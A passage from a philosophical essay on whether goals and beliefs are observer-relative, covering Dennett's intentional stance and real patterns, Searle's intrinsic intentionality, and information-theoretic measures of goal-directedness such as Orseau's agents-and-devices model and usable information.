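Dennett also concludes from the contest that the Martians can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. They can study their own bodies from the physical stance, but they can't take only that stance. If they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, he says, "they view themselves as intentional systems." They must also take the intentional stance towards each other if, for instance, they want to learn what another Martian knows. He credits the philosopher Stuart Hampshire with making this point forcefully. Dennett also considers whether intelligent beings might have no use for observing, theorising, predicting or communicating, and says he can't see why anyone would call such beings intelligent.

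Dennett moves too quickly here from having beliefs to ascribing them. A mouse may believe that there is cheese on its right without having any thoughts about beliefs, and a Martian might predict the Dow Jones without thinking of itself as a predictor. But to take part in the contest and accept that it has lost, the Martian has to recognise that it expected one thing and another happened, which means treating itself as something that can be mistaken. Comparing predictions, correcting errors and asking for advice all seem to require some idea of belief, so Dennett's claim is plausible for beings who do these things.

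We can't avoid ascribing beliefs to ourselves, but that does not prove that the ascriptions are true. Some optical illusions persist even after we have measured the lines and know they are equal. Still, it would be odd for the Martians to conclude that there are no beliefs at all, because they would have to accept that nobody believed their conclusion. Dennett's argument is effective against a cleverer observer who claims that nobody has beliefs, but less effective against one who claims that Martians have beliefs and human beings do not. Such a Martian understands what beliefs are but sees no need to ascribe them to us, just as an engineer sees no need to ascribe desires to a thermostat.

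### Three things that might depend on the observer

Whether to take the intentional stance depends on the observer's purposes, as it did with the chess computer. Its usefulness also depends on the observer, since it lets us make predictions we couldn't otherwise make, while the Martians would learn nothing new about our movements from it. Nozick's objection is worrying only if the truth of an ascription depends on the observer too, which doesn't follow from either point.

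Whether something helps an observer can be a matter of fact even if the answer differs between observers. A stool helps a child reach a high shelf and is no use to a tall adult, but anyone can check that both claims are true. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, make a similar point about belief. Suppose that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say that it is raining. The sentence is then partly about Smith, but it is still true or false.

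Dennett accepts that the decision is up to the observer and denies that the truth is. He has more difficulty with whether the stance helps. When he answers Nozick, he appeals to how *accurately* the stance predicts people, which is the same for everyone. But accuracy can't exclude the lectern, and helpfulness, which does, seems to exclude people too when the observer is a Martian. Dennett needs a standard that gives the same answer for every observer and still keeps the lectern out, which is why it matters so much to him that the Martians are missing a pattern. (He later looked for such a standard in how briefly an observer can describe the pattern, while other researchers have built the observer's limits into the definition of a goal.)

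Some of Dennett's readers accept that all three depend on the observer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It uses Dennett's Martians to illustrate this, although he introduced them to resist the idea. But the post agrees with him that how well the stance works *for a given observer* is an objective fact. On this view, a language model really is an agent if it behaves like one and we have no other way of understanding it that works equally well. It would stop looking like an agent to someone who understood its mechanism perfectly, though that person might still treat it as one to save time.

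On this view, engineers could stop a program from being an agent, at least relative to themselves, just by learning more about it. That may be acceptable if "agent" is only a label for things we understand best in a certain way, but it is much harder to accept about people. If a neuroscientist learned to predict every movement of a thirsty patient, the patient would still want water.

Observers who are *less* clever than the system create a similar problem. Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. The child realises that his father must have some beliefs about it that the child can't understand or express. This thought seems true, but it would contradict itself if the father's beliefs, relative to the child, were only those the child could put into words. Fodor and Lepore use the example against the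 view that people ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves, but it counts equally against making the truth of an ascription depend on what a particular observer can do.

Interpretationists can avoid these results by choosing one standard observer. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, compares this with the view that something is morally good if and only if an idealised impartial human would judge it good. On that view, someone from another society who disagrees with the judgment is mistaken. Similarly, if people have whatever beliefs an ideal *human* interpreter would ascribe to them, then Martians who deny that we have any are wrong, however good their physics. But this makes human interpretation the standard for all minds. Byrne notes that it seems to rule out believers whose language no human could interpret, and a Martian might reasonably ask why the standard interpreter should not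 be a Martian.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

Searle has a more direct answer to Nozick. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he calls a feature *intrinsic* if it exists independently of any observer, and *observer-relative* if it exists only in relation to observers or users. An object's mass is intrinsic and would stay the same if we all died. Being a bathtub is observer-relative, because an object is a bathtub only to people who use it as one.

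Searle applies the distinction to intentionality with three sentences about thirst. If someone who hasn't had a drink all day says "I am thirsty", she reports a desire that is intrinsic to her. If she says that her lawn is thirsty, the lawn only behaves *as if* it wanted water. If she says that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty", the words really do mean that, but only because French speakers use them that way. Searle calls this *derived* intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *speech acts and intentionality* explains that, for Searle, the meaning of language depends on the mind's intrinsic intentionality, which is biologically more basic.

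On this view, our thirst is as intrinsic to us as our mass, so the Martians are either right or wrong about it, whether or not they need the intentional stance to predict us. However useful we find it to ascribe desires to a thermostat, it only behaves as if it had them, like the lawn.

Searle argues that anyone who gives up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must say that everything has a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom. Dennett can reply that physics predicts where the water will go without mentioning desires. But the Martians could say the same about us, so this reply works only if Dennett can answer Nozick's objection. Searle doesn't face that problem, but he has to explain how anyone could tell which systems have intrinsic desires, given that a system with as-if desires might be equally predictable.

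The dispute may also rest on a misunderstanding. Van Moer argues that most philosophers have failed to notice that a thing's intentionality could be partly intrinsic and partly observer-relative, and that many have confused "intrinsic" with "original". Intentionality is original if it doesn't come from some other mind, but it may still depend on things outside the system. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, for example, what a person's thoughts about water refer to depends partly on which liquid is in the local rivers, and not only on what is inside the person. But the liquid is not an observer, and the thoughts don't get their meaning from another mind.

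### Who interprets the interpreter?

Searle's distinction suggests a further objection to the view that goals exist only in relation to an observer. An observer who ascribes goals to a fox must have beliefs of her own. If she has them only because somebody else ascribes them to her, that person's beliefs need the same explanation, and so on without end. Two people could interpret each other, but then each person's beliefs would depend on the other's, which would leave both unexplained.

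Suggesting that the interpreter is a computer program in the brain wouldn't help. Searle holds that computation is observer-relative, which implies that the program would need an interpreter too. Preston traces this position to Searle's view of symbols.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* proposes that our sense of having beliefs and desires comes from one part of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts. That may be how people find out what they believe, but it doesn't explain what gives them beliefs. The interpreting part must already represent the parts it interprets, so the regress continues inside the head.

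Byrne finds the problem in the definition of interpretationism, which he calls "interpretivism". In the version he examines, a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. To ascribe a belief is to have a belief about someone, so the definition assumes that interpreters have beliefs. Byrne thinks this gives us a reason to deny that the definition explains what having a belief *consists* in, though he doesn't think it makes the definition false. If he is right, this version of interpretationism can't support the constitutive licence.

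Dennett replies that nobody's goals are intrinsic, including the interpreter's. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to hibernate in a capsule for centuries and builds a robot to protect it. The robot finds its own energy and avoids dangers its owner never thought of, but its goals still derive from the owner's. Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes.

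This would end the regress if natural selection didn't itself need interpreting. But Fodor and Lepore point out that Dennett also thinks we have to take the intentional stance towards evolution, or "Mother Nature", to say what anything evolved for. They find this mysterious. Telling a story in which Father Erosion wants to wash away the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him makes no difference to whether preventing erosion is the ecological function of forests. If evolution gives us our goals whatever stance anyone takes, the regress stops at something that is not observer-relative. If it doesn't, evolution would need interpreting as much as we do. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) similarly argues that Dennett's appeal to evolution doesn't rescue him from circularity.

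Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, accepts that the regress has to stop at something independent of observers. He builds on a proposal by Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne. A frog flicks its tongue at a fly because natural selection has wired it to do so. Its behaviour is directed at the fly, but it doesn't think of the fly as food, or as anything else. Slors holds that this simple directedness exists whether or not anyone ascribes it. Beliefs that describe the world as being a certain way came later, when humans developed shared practices of ascribing them. The first interpreters started with the kind of directedness that frogs have, so they didn't need anyone to interpret them.

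Slors's proposal stops the regress, but he admits that we may not yet be able to explain in practice how creatures without such beliefs came to ascribe them. He also concedes a good deal to Searle. If the frog's behaviour is directed at flies regardless of what anyone thinks, then the frog has a goal, at least in a minimal sense, and a Martian who denied it would be wrong. Only beliefs, and desires that involve concepts, would still depend on interpretation.

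Interpretationists can reply more simply by leaving the interpreter out. Dennett's 1981 view requires only that the intentional stance *would* work, not that anyone takes it. Byrne points out that Lewis never needed an interpreter either. Lewis asked how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out.

Two of Byrne's examples show why interpretationists are better off without the interpreter. In the first, a man with extraordinary senses believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter arrived to find out what he believed, he would notice her and change his mind. In the second, a creature emits rays that confuse anyone who tries to interpret it, so an interpreter would get its beliefs wrong. But the man's behaviour while he is alone can still fit the belief that he is alone, even though nobody can be there to check.

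This reply has to take into account what people would have done as well as what they did. Byrne describes someone who notices a rabbit while walking through a forest, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. The walker's actual behaviour would have been the same if they had not noticed the rabbit. But if they had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, they would have mentioned the rabbit, so they must have believed it was there.

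Leaving out the interpreter ends the regress, because one person's beliefs no longer depend on anyone else's. But it doesn't remove the circularity that Slors, like McGregor and Chrisley, finds in Dennett, who explains belief in terms of the intentional stance and the intentional stance in terms of belief. Someone who already knows what beliefs are can use Dennett's definition to decide which systems have them, but Martians who had never heard of belief couldn't learn from it what beliefs are. McGregor and Chrisley therefore propose starting with systems described in purely physical terms and asking which of them an observer can't predict without ascribing something like beliefs and goals.

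## Is a pattern real if only some observers can use it?

Dennett needed a standard that would exclude the lectern, include the stockbroker and give every observer the same answer. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he looked for one in information theory. On his definition, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if only a few observers, or none, can use it.

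Dennett thought beliefs were real in roughly the way centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by cutting an object open, but physicists can't easily do without it. He contrasted it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless for prediction.

### Nine hundred dots

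Dennett's simplest example is a set of six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, to make five black bars. It also added varying amounts of noise. Frame D is almost perfect, frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F looks completely random.

One way to send a frame is to go through the dots in order and say whether each is black or white. This list, the *bit map*, takes 900 bits, one per dot, and works for any frame. For frame D, it is shorter to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 9.8 bits. But listing the exceptions one by one also puts them in an order, which the receiver doesn't need. It is more efficient to number all the possible sets of exceptions and send only the number of the right set.

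The table shows roughly how many bits are needed to encode the exceptions if the noise flips a given share of the dots. The rule for the bars adds a few more bits.

| Share of dots flipped | Naming each exception | Efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 883 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,208 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 4,416 bits | 900 bits |

The cruder method stops saving bits at about 10% noise. Someone who knew no other method would conclude that there are no bars in frames A and C, although anyone can see them. The efficient code still saves up to 170 bits on these frames, so by Dennett's definition the bars are there. At 50% noise, a dot that should be black is as likely to be white as black, and knowing about the bars doesn't help. Dennett accepts that there are then no bars, even though the program was written to print them.

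Calling a frame "A" to shorten its description would be cheating. A code has to work for every possible frame, and there are so many that each name would need 900 bits. Dennett objected to the lectern's desires for a similar reason, since he had made them up to fit a single case.

The noise in frame F came from a computer's random number generator, a short program that produces the same series every time it starts from the same number. Anyone with the program and the starting number could reproduce the frame exactly. If these take fewer than 900 bits to state, frame F has a pattern after all by his definition, though nobody could find it by looking at the frame.

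Dennett thought it was common for a pattern to be visible to some observers but not others. If someone converted a noisy image made of dots into a string of letters and digits, each standing for four dots, we would probably see no pattern in the string, but a creature with different senses might. An observer's knowledge also affects which patterns they can see. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard.

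Two observers can also use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a pattern of bars, treats the rest as noise, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in that noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that people choose between them according to how much time they have and how dangerous a mistake would be. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's.

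### A chess player made of cells

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. One rule determines every step. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the next step perfectly, so we know as much about the physics of this world as Dennett's Martians know about ours.

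Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that changes shape over four steps, then regains its original shape one square further along a diagonal. It seems to move because different cells turn on. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its original shape. An observer who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without checking every cell, though stray cells sometimes spoil the prediction.

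In principle, someone could build a computer out of these parts and program it to play chess against itself. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. An observer using only the rule for cells would have to follow trillions of them through a few hundred thousand steps to predict the next move. But an observer who knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves could just look for White's best move. This prediction could fail if the program played badly or debris broke the machine, but it would take a tiny fraction of the work.

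Dennett treats this as the same kind of saving as in the frames, but here the starting position and the rule already give a complete description of everything that will happen on the grid, in about ten trillion bits. Knowing that the machine plays chess might shorten the description of the starting position, but it mainly saves calculation. It also leaves out most of the data, since it lets us predict the moves and not the individual cells. Dennett allows for such inexact descriptions, but his definition counts only bits and doesn't measure the calculation they save.

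The example does answer one objection to the intentional stance. An observer of the Game of Life can know all the physics and still learn something by discovering that the machine plays chess. Because every cell is visible, the discovery isn't a guess about hidden parts.

### Two accounts of Ella

Dennett's most controversial example applies this to a person. Brown and Jones have each worked out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations mostly agree, but each treats some of her behaviour as noise that the other can explain. Both predict her well. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve.

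Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett says it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better, because Brown has also made mistakes, for example about whether she would order steak or lobster, and dismissed them as noise. Dennett grants that in the last seconds somebody examining the details could have seen that Brown would be right. But that would mean dropping the intentional stance, and the same kind of evidence would favour Jones on other occasions.

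Dennett concludes that there may be two real patterns in Ella's behaviour and no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Choosing between them "would indeed be up to the observer". But he doesn't accept every interpretation. Someone who insisted that Ella had wanted to live, and had mistaken the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, would be inventing beliefs to save a theory.

Dennett must therefore give up part of what he claimed in 1981. He can still say that both patterns exist whoever is looking, and that the lectern has no comparable pattern, but not that what someone believes or wants is always a fact that observers can only discover. He had already allowed for unclear cases, such as self-deception, in which no interpretation fits well. In Ella's case, two interpretations fit very well but contradict each other about something very important.

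Someone who knew both interpretations could probably judge the chances better than someone who used only one. Suppose that Brown and Jones each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about Ella and get 90 right. They are both right on 85 occasions and both wrong on five, and they disagree on the other ten, where each is right five times. A third observer who consulted both could be 94% confident when they agreed and would give even odds when they disagreed. The best prediction on the disputed questions would be that Ella could go either way, so an interpretationist could say that she had no settled belief or desire about them. That preserves Dennett's claim that there is no deeper fact, but it leaves the observer less choice about how to interpret her.

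### Five views of one success

Dennett compares his position with those of four other philosophers, all of whom agree that ascribing beliefs and desires predicts people well.

Jerry Fodor is the strongest realist of the five. He holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain, which he takes to be sentences in an inner language. He thinks the noise in behaviour comes from slips and accidents that partly hide an orderly process, as the noise in the frames partly hides the bars.

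Dennett replies that orderly results don't need an orderly process behind them. He made another set of frames by scattering dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly taking three dots at random from a column and giving them all the colour of the majority. The result looks very like bars with sharp edges, although nothing in the process specified edges. Dennett suspects that putting beliefs into words similarly makes them seem more definite than anything in the brain, because words are separate and definite.

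Davidson, like Dennett, looks for the pattern in what people say and do. He accepts that different interpretations can fit the same person equally well, but compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the differences. Switching temperature scales never changes the prediction of whether water will freeze, but Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella differently, disagree about whether she will live. Dennett therefore calls himself a milder realist than Davidson.

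Richard Rorty's view is milder still, that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett answers that we could say the same of astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. But nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". People who predict their neighbours by ascribing beliefs to them do much better than chance, and agreement among the predictors can't explain that success.

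Paul Churchland, at the opposite extreme from Fodor, denies that beliefs exist. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we will stop talking about beliefs. Dennett agrees that a complete description of the brain would predict some of what we now call noise, but few people would want to use it if it were nearly as long as the bit map. Even if people did use it, Jones's success suggests that the older pattern would still be real. When asked whether his view was realism or instrumentalism, Dennett said the view was clearer than either label.

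### What counts as recognising a pattern?

In "Pattern and Being" (1993), John Haugeland pointed out that "pattern" can mean an orderly arrangement or something for an observer to recognise. Counting bits measures how orderly an arrangement is. But recognition can be correct or mistaken, and Haugeland wanted to know what makes it one or the other.

Haugeland's main example was chess. A rook can be made of wood or plastic, or be a symbol on a screen, so its shape and material don't make it a rook. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that, for Haugeland, we can recognise a piece as a rook or a pawn because we know the *constitutive standards* of chess, which include its rules. If someone moves a rook diagonally, a competent player objects that the move is illegal, or decides that the piece was a bishop, rather than concluding that rooks sometimes move diagonally.

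For beliefs and desires, the corresponding standard is rationality. An observer who thinks a fox wants a rabbit must be willing to say that the fox made a mistake or didn't want the rabbit after all. An observer who would accept anything the fox did as a way of getting the rabbit hasn't recognised a desire. Haugeland thus adds something Dennett's definition leaves out, because we can have a short description of the data without knowing what would count as getting it wrong.

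But people invented the rules of chess. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland's account remains close to conventionalism and provides too weak a kind of objectivity. If rationality were also just our standard, a Martian with a different one might correctly deny that the fox wants anything. Haugeland could reply that it isn't up to us whether a fox meets the standard, but the observer would still choose the standard.

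### Which patterns to keep

Other philosophers have tried to make Dennett's definition stricter. Don Ross proposed in 2000 that everything that exists is a real pattern, whether it belongs to physics, biology or economics. This view became known as rainforest realism, in contrast to W. V. Quine's preference for a "desert landscape" containing as few kinds of thing as possible. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman takes a real pattern to be something we need in order to make generalisations that hold for new cases.

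Ladyman and Ross gave a full definition of a real pattern in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, says they wanted to avoid both a huge number of real patterns and patterns whose reality depends on how much noise an observer will tolerate. They require that a pattern allow predictions about new data and have an efficient encoding. They measure efficiency by *logical depth*, which is roughly the amount of calculation it takes to produce something from its shortest description. They also require that no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern that takes less calculation.

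This comes close to the standard Dennett needed. It rules out the lectern's desire to stay put, because we can predict the lectern with less calculation without ascribing a desire to it. It allows the stockbroker's beliefs, because the Martians' alternative of predicting his order from the movements of particles takes far more calculation. The Martians' willingness to do the extra work doesn't matter. If no physically possible device could do all those calculations, the Martians' method wouldn't count as an alternative.

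McAllister objects that we can't use physics to decide which devices are possible while we are still trying to find out what exists. That is a serious problem for a theory of everything, but less so for someone who takes physics for granted and only wants to know whether a fox has goals. He also objects that the definition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, whereas oceanographers find several in measurements of sea height. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity, and tides and currents cause smaller variations.

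Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, offer a simpler test. A pattern passes if it still helps shorten the description of the data once we know the other patterns in it. The spin, the gravity and the tides all pass, because each accounts for something the others don't.

McAllister thinks that no test can separate real patterns from unreal ones, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are. We can describe any set of measurements as the sum of any pattern and whatever is left over. Whether a pattern shortens the description depends partly on how much noise surrounds it, which has nothing to do with the pattern. A pattern that predicts badly is still in the data, with more noise than we expected. He also argues that since the world causes all the data, something in the world must cause every part of it.

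The last step is doubtful. A restaurant bill of £70 is the sum of £1,000 and minus £930, but that doesn't mean anyone ordered £1,000 worth of food. Only some ways of dividing up a number match what happened. But McAllister is right that noise can hide a real cause, as it does in frame F, so failing to find a pattern in someone's behaviour doesn't prove that they have no goals.

MIT Press published McAllister's and Ladyman's chapters in a 2026 collection on Dennett's idea. Dennett had planned to reply to every chapter but died before he could, according to *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona interview with one of the editors.

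Andersen (2024) argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that critics who invent perverse patterns misunderstand the definition's purpose, which is to specify what kind of thing a pattern is, not which patterns matter. This is a good defence of the definition, but it means that the definition alone can't establish whether foxes have goals.

In "Really Real Patterns" (2021), Tyler Millhouse proposes a different restriction, which concerns the interpretation an observer uses to match a pattern to a physical system. The more complicated the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary. Millhouse measures this complexity by the length of the computer program that would carry out the interpretation. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* explains that the program can be short if physical states that count as the same are similar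 to each other and different from the rest.

Putnam's rock does very badly on this test, because the interpretation needs a separate label for each of the rock's conditions, which makes it at least as long as the series of states it produces. The chess player in the Game of Life does much better, because the same stream of gliders always stands for the same move. But the test doesn't exclude the bedside lamp that "wants" to be lit after an odd number of presses, because lit and dark are easy to tell apart and the goal can be stated briefly.

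### Is a pattern in behaviour a goal?

Most real patterns, such as those of the tides or a glider, have nothing to do with goals. Saying that a glider wants to reach the corner of the grid predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from its shape. If an eater destroys it, no other pattern heads for the corner in its place. The chess player, by contrast, responds to each threat in a different way, and its responses all tend towards checkmate. The shortest useful description of its behaviour includes an outcome that it acts to bring about, which is all that the minimal definition of a goal requires.

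Ladyman gives a reason to be careful with the Game of Life example. The cells are the only evidence for gliders, whereas scientists usually accept that something exists when different kinds of evidence point to it. Many physicists and chemists came to believe in atoms because very different experiments gave the same number of them. We can test for goals in a similar way. If a fox is hungry, it should hunt, raid dustbins and take food from a trap, and a vet should find that its stomach is empty. An observer is unlikely to have tailored an ascription that works in all these cases. Even so, tests like these can't rule out the cheese-hating mouse.

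Engel (1995) argues in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* that the idea of a pattern is too weak to support realism about beliefs, since flocks of birds and shapes in the clouds are patterns too. We know how an object's centre of gravity is related to the physical forces on it, but Dennett doesn't say what physical structures are related to beliefs in the same way.

Dennett can at least explain why beliefs are not like faces in the clouds. He asks us to imagine a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York and the same sign in Tokyo. The New York sign will draw a bigger crowd because more people there will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. An observer who knows this can change what people do by changing what they believe, whereas seeing a face in a cloud gives nobody any control over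 the weather. Engel could accept this and still ask what happens inside the people who read the sign.

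## How do an observer's limits decide which systems look goal-directed?

Dennett's definition of a pattern is based on the length of a description in bits and leaves out the calculation needed to use it. Real observers have limited memory and computing power, and some have much more of one than of the other. Two observers with the same evidence about a system can therefore have good reason to describe it differently.

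### Forty-eight bits or two

The triangle on the grid in *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, illustrates this trade. A device rule lists a move for each of 24 situations, which combine the triangle's last move (four possibilities) with what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of four balloons). Picking one of four moves takes two bits, so a complete list takes 48 bits. Naming one of the four balloons as the triangle's goal takes only two bits.

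An observer with the list can look up the next move. An observer who knows only that the triangle's goal is the magenta balloon still has to work out which way to go. One method is to count outwards from the balloon. The open squares next to it are one step away, their open neighbours are two, and so on across the grid. The best move from any square is to a neighbouring square with a lower number. Orseau and colleagues solved a planning problem of this sort for each balloon. The two bits include neither the planning method nor the map of the walls.

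The 48-bit list can make the triangle follow a wall but can't guide it through a maze, because two junctions may look the same to the triangle and require different turns. On a grid of 100 squares, a list that led to the magenta balloon from anywhere would need a move for every square, which takes 200 bits. Lists for all four balloons would take 800 bits.

An observer who has a good memory but can't plan will therefore predict a system better from a list of its behaviour, while one who can plan but remembers little will do better by ascribing goals to it. Someone who has watched a postman for years may know all his turns by heart, while a newcomer with a street map could work them out from the addresses on the letters. Neither is wrong about the postman, but the newcomer has more practical reason to talk about his goals.

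Using a goal to predict behaviour takes more calculation than looking up a reaction in a list, but less than calculating the movement of every particle, as Dennett's Martians do. Someone who has never learned chess, for example, can't use the aim of checkmate to predict anything. Observers who can calculate every particle's movement can do without goals, but as observers become more capable, they may start to find goals useful long before they reach that point.

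### What if computing were free?

Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer with unlimited computing power, who allows for every mechanical rule a computer could follow and halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in the program that states it. By the *invariance theorem*, translating a description from one programming language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits, because the same translating program works for every description. This greatly reduces the difference between mechanical descriptions and descriptions in terms of goals.

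In this case, the translating program is a planner that takes any goal, finds the best move and makes it. Adding the description of a goal to this program produces a mechanical rule that behaves exactly as the agent would. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits to describe. Wanting the magenta balloon then takes 2 bits to describe as a goal and 1,002 bits as a mechanism. A very complicated goal that takes 50,000 bits to describe takes 51,000 bits as a mechanism.

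A difference of 1,000 bits allows the odds in favour of an agent to reach 2 to the power of 1,000, but no higher, however long the observer watches and however cleverly the system behaves. The limit also depends on the programming language, and would fall to almost zero bits in a language with a built-in command for planning. This weakens the evidential licence, because an observer with unlimited computing power can't treat the brevity of a goal as ever stronger evidence that the system has one.

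The difference can grow again if the observer penalises descriptions for computing time as well as length. Orseau and colleagues suggest using the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Each doubling of the running time counts roughly as one extra bit of length. Suppose a chess program considers 30 moves at every turn. If it looks ten turns ahead, it has about 590 trillion sequences to examine, which adds 49 bits. If it looks 40 turns ahead, it adds 196 bits. The penalty on the mechanical description therefore grows the further ahead the program plans, and the difference has no fixed limit.

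But this comparison is lopsided, because Orseau and colleagues count the devices' calculations but not the agents' planning. They point out that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal twice, but they don't explain why two is the right factor. If the observer counted the agents' planning too, the difference would shrink back to roughly the length of the planner, because both descriptions would involve the same calculation.

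The speed prior therefore favours goals only for an observer who can plan with little computation. People may be such observers, since anyone who can plan a walk to the shops can use the same ability to predict a neighbour's walk. Orseau and colleagues mention that the weights could depend on an observer's own computing limits and background knowledge, but they don't develop the idea. Such dependence would create a difficulty for the constitutive licence, because if having a goal consists in being easier to describe with one, somebody has to specify which observer is describing the system.

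### Information that an observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) includes the observer's limits in the measure of information. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, the information that one thing carries about another is what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from it. Intercepted coded messages may therefore contain complete information about an enemy's plans, even if nobody can break the code. Xu and colleagues wanted a measure that would give such messages a low score until someone deciphers them.

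They start with the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. An observer's surprise at an event is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave it. The *usable information* that a clue carries about an event is:

usable information = (lowest average surprise without the clue) − (lowest average surprise with the clue)

The observer may choose the best method in each case, but only from those they can use.

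We can apply Xu and colleagues' measure to the triangle, although they weren't writing about goals. Suppose the triangle is where four winding corridors meet, each leading to a different balloon. It is equally likely to want any of the balloons, so an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which corridor the triangle will enter. Someone then gives the observer a map and names the balloon the triangle wants.

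| Corridors the observer can trace on the map | Average surprise left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| None | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The observer who can trace two corridors knows the answer half the time. The rest of the time, they rule out those two and guess between the others, which leaves 1 bit of surprise. In Shannon's theory, the map and the name of the balloon carry 2 bits for all three observers.

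*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", and the two measures are equal if the observer can use every possible method. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a system's internal states may contain a lot of information about something in a form that a simple predictor can't use.

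Computing can also create usable information, which is impossible on Shannon's measure. If somebody traces the corridors in coloured ink, the map becomes useful to the observer who couldn't trace any of them, although the ink adds nothing that wasn't already on the map. The amount of usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. It may be easy to predict a system's moves from its goal but hard to work out the goal from the moves, or the other way round.

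This makes the practical licence precise. Once we know which methods an observer can use, it is a matter of fact that learning the triangle's goal improves their predictions by 1.5 bits on average. On a particular occasion the information may make the prediction worse, for example if the triangle takes a wrong turn.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer can find in a given amount of computing time. For each time limit, they look for the program that minimises the sum of its own length and the average surprise left for someone who uses it. They call this program's length *epiplexity*.

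Finzi and colleagues' approach fills a gap in Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life. An observer with enough time can predict the game using only the short rule for cells, but one with less time needs more concepts, such as gliders and other objects, and learning these takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they think it probably does.

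They also trained neural networks on three simpler worlds, each a row of 64 cells, to predict how the row would look after 48 steps. Each world's rule takes only eight bits to write down. The networks quickly learned to predict one world and could predict another no better than random noise. On the third, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure, though none of it was a goal. But an observer short of time might need to include checkmate in a description of Dennett's chess machine for the same reason they would need to include gliders.

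### A ball that seems to act

An observer's memory can affect what looks like an agent even if the observer does no planning. In *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) imagine an observer who can only watch and remember. If the observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memories, but something different happens next, the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. They call this an *apparent action*.

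Suppose someone throws a ball into the air, and an observer sees only its current height. The ball is at two metres twice, and it goes higher the first time but lower the second. To an observer with no memory, the ball seems to have acted. An observer who remembers its previous height can tell whether it is rising or falling, so the ball no longer seems to act.

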